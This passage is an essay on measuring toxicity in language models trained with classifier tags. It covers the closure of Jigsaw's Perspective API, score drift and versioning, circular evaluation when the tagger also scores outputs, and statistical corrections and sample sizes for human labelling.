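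A fixed classifier also goes out of date. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Perspective needed retraining because slurs and coded language keep changing, but criticise Jigsaw for retraining it without version numbers or a record of changes. A copy of Detoxify from 2021 was not trained on coded insults that people began to use in 2025. Its scores would stay the same but agree less with human readers' judgments over time.

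### The closure of Perspective

Jigsaw had told users about the closure by 8 January 2026, when a GitHub user copied the message from Jigsaw's private mailing group into *Add Perspective API* (qixils, 2026), a proposal to add Perspective to a list of products that Google has discontinued. Jigsaw says the service will remain active until 31 December 2026 and that it won't directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas in February, so researchers without access had only a few weeks to apply. As of early December, there is no sign of an extension.

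Jigsaw's explanation is that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. In 2023, Vasserman told Tech Brew that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

Tag control depends on Perspective's scores, so once the service closes, nobody will be able to measure it for new text from models trained with Perspective tags. These include Gehman and colleagues' model and the NVIDIA models. The claim that people find the text less toxic doesn't depend on Perspective, so researchers can still test it with human raters or another classifier, provided that somebody has kept the outputs or can still run the model.

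Filtering experiments like the one by Welbl and colleagues will also become impossible to repeat in full. If their document scores survive, another team could rebuild the filtered corpus, but it couldn't apply the same filter to a newer corpus or give a new model a comparable score.

Published model outputs are the main safeguard. Pozzobon and colleagues could rescore older work only because other teams had released their models' text or, in UDDIA's case, shared it on request. The rescored results for HELM, RealToxicityPrompts, DExperts and UDDIA remain available in Cohere Labs' public dataset *black-box-api-challenges*.

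### What the archive preserves

Hartmann and colleagues have saved a much larger set of scores. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, they sent 6,162,826 records from 77 public datasets to Perspective and obtained scores for 5,897,618 of them, or 95.7%. Most of the records that failed were in languages Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. For each record, the archive includes the toxicity score and five related scores, such as insult and threat.

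The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, HateCheck, nearly two million records from Civil Comments, and 196,759 records from a toxicity dataset linked to Korbak and colleagues' paper. Researchers could run Detoxify on these records and compare its scores with the archived ones, even after Perspective closes. If people then labelled a sample of the texts that both classifiers passed, the labels would show how much abuse both miss. The Korbak records would suit this test better than Civil Comments, because Detoxify was trained on Civil Comments and may do unusually well on it.

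RealToxicityPrompts now has scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026. Researchers can track how an individual text's score has drifted if its scores from all three dates survive. Hartmann and colleagues mention measuring drift as a natural next use of the archive, but they haven't done it.

However, the archive can't restore the versions of Perspective that earlier studies used. Its scores date from the summer of 2026, and a text that NVIDIA's tagger passed in 2022 may have a different score in the archive. Perspective's responses don't include a version number, so Hartmann and colleagues recorded the time of each request instead. If Jigsaw updated the model during those 14 weeks, the timestamps could help locate the change but not identify the versions involved.

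The archive also contains identifiers instead of the texts. This respects the original datasets' licences and limits the spread of abusive material, but users have to get the texts from the original sources, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

Above all, the archive can't score a new model's outputs, because it only contains scores for existing texts. It will almost never include a newly generated sentence, and it gives no rule for working out how Perspective would have scored one.

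A researcher could train a new classifier to reproduce the archived scores. It might give a rough estimate of how well the tags control a model trained with Perspective tags. But the archived texts are mostly human-written, and the classifier could be least accurate on model outputs that differ from them. Using it to test whether human readers would find the outputs less toxic would still be circular, because it was trained on scores from the same classifier that supplied the tags.

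### Versioning in the replacements

For people who run websites, replacing Perspective is fairly simple. On the support forum of Discourse, a maker of forum software, the advice to users of its Perspective plug-in is to switch to general language models. A moderator needs a tool that makes sensible decisions now. A researcher who wants to compare results across years also needs one that stays the same, and the available replacements differ in this respect:

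| Scorer | Can users keep one version? | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Yes, by keeping the downloaded weights | The weights supplied under a model's name |
| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | Yes, by keeping the downloaded weights | The prompt that defines what is harmful |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Not through its "latest" name | The model behind that name |
| Hosted general language models | Only while the provider keeps that version available | The model and the prompt |

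The entry for OpenAI is based on Hartmann and colleagues, who say that the service offers a single name, "omni-moderation-latest", and that the model behind it may change. The service is free and has a fixed list of thirteen categories. They think it recreates the conditions that made researchers dependent on Perspective.

Researchers who use a guard model have to keep its prompt as well as its weights, because changing a sentence in the prompt's definition of harm can change the scores as much as retraining the model would.

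Hosted language models change quickly. In the Discourse discussion, one user complained that Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough and was told it was already several versions old. Upgrading makes sense for a forum moderator, but it would prevent a researcher from directly comparing new scores with earlier ones.

Some evaluation tools already keep good track of test versions. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains a widely used collection of language-model tests, each with a version number. Contributors must raise the number whenever a change makes new results incompatible with earlier ones, and they record the date and the reason. The number doesn't control the version of any outside scorer the test uses, so scores from a test that used Perspective would still have drifted.

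Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available toxicity classifier has both a citable, fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures and where it stops being valid. They have asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's model versions for each language, along with the annotation guidelines and remaining score data. If the release included the versions that tagged the earlier studies' training text, researchers could measure tag control again and score new outputs on the old scale.

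## How can a study be designed without the circle?

A study avoids the circle when the people or classifier used to score the final model had no part in tagging the training text or choosing the settings. A small team can run such a study. Korbak and colleagues' models were small enough to train in well under a day each on a single modern data-centre chip, by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Human labelling will probably take more time and effort than training. Machine scores can reduce the number of human labels a team needs, but only people can find abuse that every available classifier misses.

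### A different judge for each job

The work could be divided like this:

| Job | Judge |
|---|---|
| Tagging the training text | Classifier A for one model, classifier B for another |
| Choosing thresholds and settings | Classifier C, on prompts that the final test doesn't use |
| Final scoring | People, on a random sample of outputs, helped by classifier D |

A team that fixes its threshold in advance can do without classifier C. With or without C, the team should settle every choice before the final scoring starts. If researchers change the threshold after seeing a disappointing result, they have used the final judge to choose a setting.

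The test prompts need the same care, since Perspective's scores determined which prompts went into RealToxicityPrompts. A random sample of web sentences avoids this problem, and the team can add fiction, political argument and several dialects. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) shows that controlling text with a classifier can work poorly when the prompts lead to text unlike the classifier's training data, so success on one kind of prompt may not carry over to another.

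Some studies of controlled generation already report separate scores. *Mix and Match* (2022) gives one accuracy figure from the classifier that guided the generation and another from outside classifiers, because a high score from the guiding classifier is to be expected. *Attribute Alignment* (2021) reports similar results from an internal and an external sentiment classifier, but both were trained on film reviews, so they may have shared some errors.

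### Two taggers and two models

Training a second model with a different tagger lets a team measure how much a score depends on which classifier tagged the training text. Classifier A tags the text for one model, and classifier B tags the same text for the other. Both classifiers then score both models, along with a model trained without tags.

The table below uses invented numbers based on the running example, in which 5% of ordinary text is toxic and each classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. We assume that 1% of each tagged model's outputs resemble "bad" text. The last two columns also assume that A and B automatically give the same result on 80% of texts and classify the rest independently.

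| Model | True toxic rate | A, independent errors | B, independent errors | A, shared errors | B, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Tagged with A | 1.73% | 1.0% | 3.35% | 1.0% | 1.47% |
| Tagged with B | 1.73% | 3.35% | 1.0% | 1.47% | 1.0% |

When the two classifiers' errors are independent, each model scores 2.35 percentage points better under its own tagger than under the other classifier, so the same-classifier scores depend on the choice of tagger.

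Scoring a single model with both classifiers could not establish this, because B might simply be stricter than A. With two models, the team can average two differences:

gap = ½ [(A-model scored by B − A-model scored by A) + (B-model scored by A − B-model scored by B)]

If B adds one point to every model's score, the first difference rises by one point and the second falls by one, so the average stays the same. A real difference in quality between the models also cancels if both classifiers measure it equally. Luck in training doesn't necessarily cancel, so the team should train each model several times from different random starting points.

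The gap includes false alarms as well as hidden abuse. In the independent case, false alarms make up about 70% of it, because the A-model has learned to avoid the harmless texts that A wrongly flags but not those that B wrongly flags. People can separate the two by reading the outputs that one classifier flags and the other passes. Among 4,096 outputs from the A-model, B would flag about 115 that A passes, and about 34 of those would be toxic.

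If the classifiers share errors, the gap shrinks to 0.47 points, although the models are as toxic as before. The other classifier measures a fourfold improvement when the real one is 2.9-fold. About 36 toxic texts among the 4,096 outputs would get past both classifiers, compared with about nine if their errors were independent. A large gap is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a small one may only mean that A and B are too similar.

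For this reason, classifiers A and B would ideally have different raters, training comments and base models, but the same written definition of toxicity.

### Correcting for known error rates

A team that knows a scorer's error rates can work backwards from the measured toxic rate to the true one. With s as the scorer's sensitivity and f as its false-positive rate, the formula is

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

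This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper on disease screening. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language models used as judges.

When a tagged model follows its tag perfectly, an independent scorer with the error rates above measures 2.83%. The correction gives (2.83 − 2) / (80 − 2), or 1.06%, which is the true rate. If the tagger is the scorer, it measures zero, and the same correction gives −2.6%, which is impossible.

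The calculation fails because the 80% and 2% describe the tagger's performance on ordinary text. The model's output contains only the kinds of text that the tagger passes, so the tagger catches no toxic texts there and raises no false alarms. Both s and f are therefore zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The score would be the same whatever the true rate was, so no correction can recover the rate from it.

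Researchers often replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a different setting, when the measured rate falls below the classifier's false-positive rate of 3.2%. This is reasonable if chance has pushed the estimate of a low rate slightly below zero. In a study of tagged models, a negative estimate would be a sign that the error rates are wrong, and replacing it with zero would hide that sign and report no toxicity.

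Partly shared errors are harder to notice. If a scorer copied 25% of the tagger's verdicts, the measured rate would be 2.1% and the corrected rate would be 0.16%, which looks plausible but is only about a seventh of the true rate.

Lee and colleagues favour the correction because researchers can label one set of texts, measure the judge's error rates on it, and use those rates on another set, even if toxicity is more or less common there. This requires the judge to have the same error rates on both sets. Tagging breaks that condition if the judge is the tagger or shares its errors.

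Using the wrong error rates can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but uncorrected scores from a third model, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting those scores with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind.

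The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The difference s − f, called Youden's J, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by J, so a low value magnifies any mistake. In the running example, the tagger's J falls from 0.78 on ordinary text to 0.39 when 1% of the tagged model's outputs resemble "bad" text.

The error rates therefore have to come from the outputs of the model under test, so people must label some of those outputs. Using error rates measured there (39% sensitivity and 0.33% false positives), a team can correct even the tagger's estimate of 1.0% to the true 1.73%. But a team that has human labels for a random sample of outputs can estimate the toxic rate just by counting the outputs labeled toxic.

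### Combining human labels with machine scores

Prediction-powered inference improves on that count by adding machine scores for many more outputs. The basic idea, introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), is to average the machine scores and then correct the average using texts that people have labelled too. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *PPI++*, add an adjustable weight, w:

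estimate = human average in the sample + w × (machine average over all outputs − machine average in the sample)

Suppose people label 2,000 outputs and call 1.2% toxic. The scorer flags 3.1% of those 2,000 but 2.83% of all the model's outputs. The sample evidently contains slightly more suspicious text than the model's outputs overall, so the estimate should come down. With a weight of 0.3, the estimate becomes 1.2 + 0.3 × (2.83 − 3.1), or 1.12%.

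*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays correct on average even if the scorer is badly biased, provided that the weight is fixed and the labelled texts are a random sample of the outputs. A poor scorer only makes the estimate less precise. If the tagger gives every output a score of zero, the part in brackets is zero and the estimate is just the human average.

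The method fails if the labels come from ordinary text. People would find 5% of such text toxic and the scorer would flag 5.9%, a difference of −0.9 points. Adding that difference to the independent scorer's 2.83% gives 1.93%, nearly double the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction does better in this case, as Lee and colleagues point out, because the error rates it uses don't depend on how common toxicity is.

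When the labels do come from the model's own outputs, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the unweighted version has a smaller variance in large samples. The table applies their formulas to the running example. It gives the number of labels each method needs for equal precision, assuming a true rate of 1.06%, a scorer sensitivity of 80% and unlimited machine scores. The numbers are scaled so that counting human labels alone needs 100.

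| Method | 2% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 100 | 100 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 330 | 40 |
| Prediction-powered, w = 1 | 205 | 30 |
| Prediction-powered, best w | 77 | 29 |

With the first scorer, two of the three methods do worse than ignoring the machine scores. The scorer wrongly flags more than two texts for every toxic text it finds, and the corrections have to remove these false alarms. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models. None of the seven judges they plotted made the Rogan–Gladen estimate more precise than human labels alone.

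Wu and Resnick (2024) advise in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that a classifier is of limited use to anyone who needs only one estimate for one dataset. A small team comparing two models could reasonably skip both methods and count human labels instead.

### Why people must read low-scoring outputs

If people label only the outputs that the independent scorer flags, they will find toxic texts amounting to 0.85% of the output but miss another 0.21% that the scorer did not flag. If they label only the outputs that the tagger flags, there may be none to label.

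Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) show in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that a classifier with high overall accuracy can still miss most toxic text. They built a simple keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million news comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones. Of the comments it passed, 4.1% were toxic, a rate that can't be measured without labels for unflagged text.

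Purely random sampling requires many labels when toxicity is rare. Wei and colleagues instead sorted the unflagged comments into groups by a second classifier's score and labelled a few in each group. They then did most of the remaining labelling in the groups whose labels varied most. Weighting each group by its real size kept the estimate unbiased. In their simulation, the best version needed up to half as many labels as random sampling.

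For a tagged model, the second classifier needs to be different from the tagger, because nearly all the outputs would have low tagger scores and sorting by those scores would do little to separate missed abuse from harmless text. The groups with the lowest scores also need a substantial sample, since a group of thousands could still contain many abusive texts even if a sample of ten contains none.

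### How many outputs to label

If people read 300 random outputs and find no toxic text, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is still about 1%. This limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs with no toxic text.

Comparing two models takes more labels when the rates are close together. The next table gives the number of outputs per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and human labels alone:

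| True rates | Outputs per model |
|---|---|
| 5% and 1.73% | 470 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |

In the running example, a few hundred labels are enough to confirm that tagging worked, but showing that one tagged model is less toxic than another takes thousands. A tie in a study with 300 labels per model is therefore not evidence that the two models are equally toxic.

Machine scores can reduce these numbers. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the share of labels saved as roughly R², the squared correlation between the machine's verdicts and people's. For toxic rates of 2% and 1%, a scorer with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate would lower the requirement from 2,300 to about 1,600, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would lower it to about 610. I would treat the last figure as a minimum, because 610 outputs with a 1%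 toxic rate would include only about one toxic text that the scorer missed.

All these figures assume independent outputs. Twenty-five continuations of one hostile prompt are not independent, so labeling one output per prompt is simplest. Giving every model the same prompts also makes the comparison more precise if the analysis pairs outputs by prompt.

### Groups, dialects and disagreement

An overall toxic rate doesn't show whether a model avoids a dialect or treats one group worse than others. Measuring a 1% toxic rate separately for every group would take thousands of labels each time. False-positive rates are often much higher, so measuring them takes fewer labels. If a classifier wrongly flags about 20% of harmless texts in a dialect, 250 harmless texts in that dialect are enough to estimate the rate to within five percentage points. The team should also compare how often each dialect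 and group appears in outputs under the "good" tag with how often it appears in the ordinary model's outputs.

The same score can mean different things for different kinds of text. Wu and Resnick found that their raters were more likely to judge a YouTube comment toxic than a Reddit or Twitter comment when both had a Perspective score of 0.5. Error rates measured on one dialect may therefore be wrong for another.

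Raters also disagree, and a majority vote hides this. A tagged model might stop writing text that everyone finds abusive but still write text that two people in five object to. With five raters per output, a study can report the share of outputs that at least one rater called toxic, the share that a majority called toxic, and the average proportion of raters who objected. Prediction-powered inference works for this average as well as for yes-or-no labels. If the claim is about a group that abuse often targets, some raters should belong to that group, and the study should report their ratings separately.

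### Cost and harm to raters

Wu and Resnick had five crowd workers label each of about 3,500 comments and aimed to pay $15 an hour. At the same pay, with five workers per output and 20 seconds per judgement, labelling 2,300 outputs from each of two models would cost about $1,900 before platform fees. The 20 seconds is a guess, but many small teams could afford the total.

At toxic rates of 1% and 2%, those 4,600 outputs would contain only about 69 toxic texts. Random sampling therefore exposes raters to less abuse than a sample chosen for high scores, although sorting by score can reduce the number of labels needed. Raters would still see some toxic texts, and the team can't reliably warn them about those that every classifier rates as harmless. Welbl and colleagues paid raters for their time instead of by the item, so nobody lost money by pausing. They also gave raters about an hour of training,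 which included a module on well-being.

### What to publish

Other researchers can check the result if the team publishes the following:

- the exact version of every classifier and judge, with thresholds, prompts and the date of each score
- which judge did each job, including the choice of settings and test prompts
- the full grid of scores from both taggers, even if the gap is small
- each scorer's sensitivity and false-positive rate on each model's outputs, with confidence intervals
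- the number of human labels, the sampling method and weights, and each rater's separate verdicts
- the prompts and all the outputs, including those that nobody labelled

Recording the date of each score helps even when a service doesn't number its versions. Wu and Resnick noticed that Perspective's scores fell sharply in May 2022, so they could estimate separately what a score meant before and after the change.

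Published outputs matter because the models may not be available later. Lorandi and Belz found 44 suitable papers when they looked for controlled-generation systems to re-test, but only 10 systems came with both code and model files. They released the generated texts from their own study. Toxic outputs may need restricted access, but releasing only identifiers would not be enough, since generated text has no other public source.

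Measuring tag control in a Perspective-tagged model requires scoring its outputs before the service closes. For claims about people's judgements, Hartmann and colleagues recommend that a new tool's scores reflect how much people agree.

### When the tagger's score is enough

Scoring the model with the classifier that tagged its training text is enough when the claim is only about whether the tags control the model's output. An engineer debugging the training code needs to know whether the "good" tag changes what the classifier measures, and human labels would add little. The same classifier can also serve as a quick first test. If its score barely changes, the team can stop before asking people to read abusive text.

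The score is also sufficient when the classifier will make the real decision. If a forum automatically blocks every post that a particular version of Detoxify flags, that version's score shows how many of a chatbot's posts the forum would block, but not how many of the remaining posts would upset its members.
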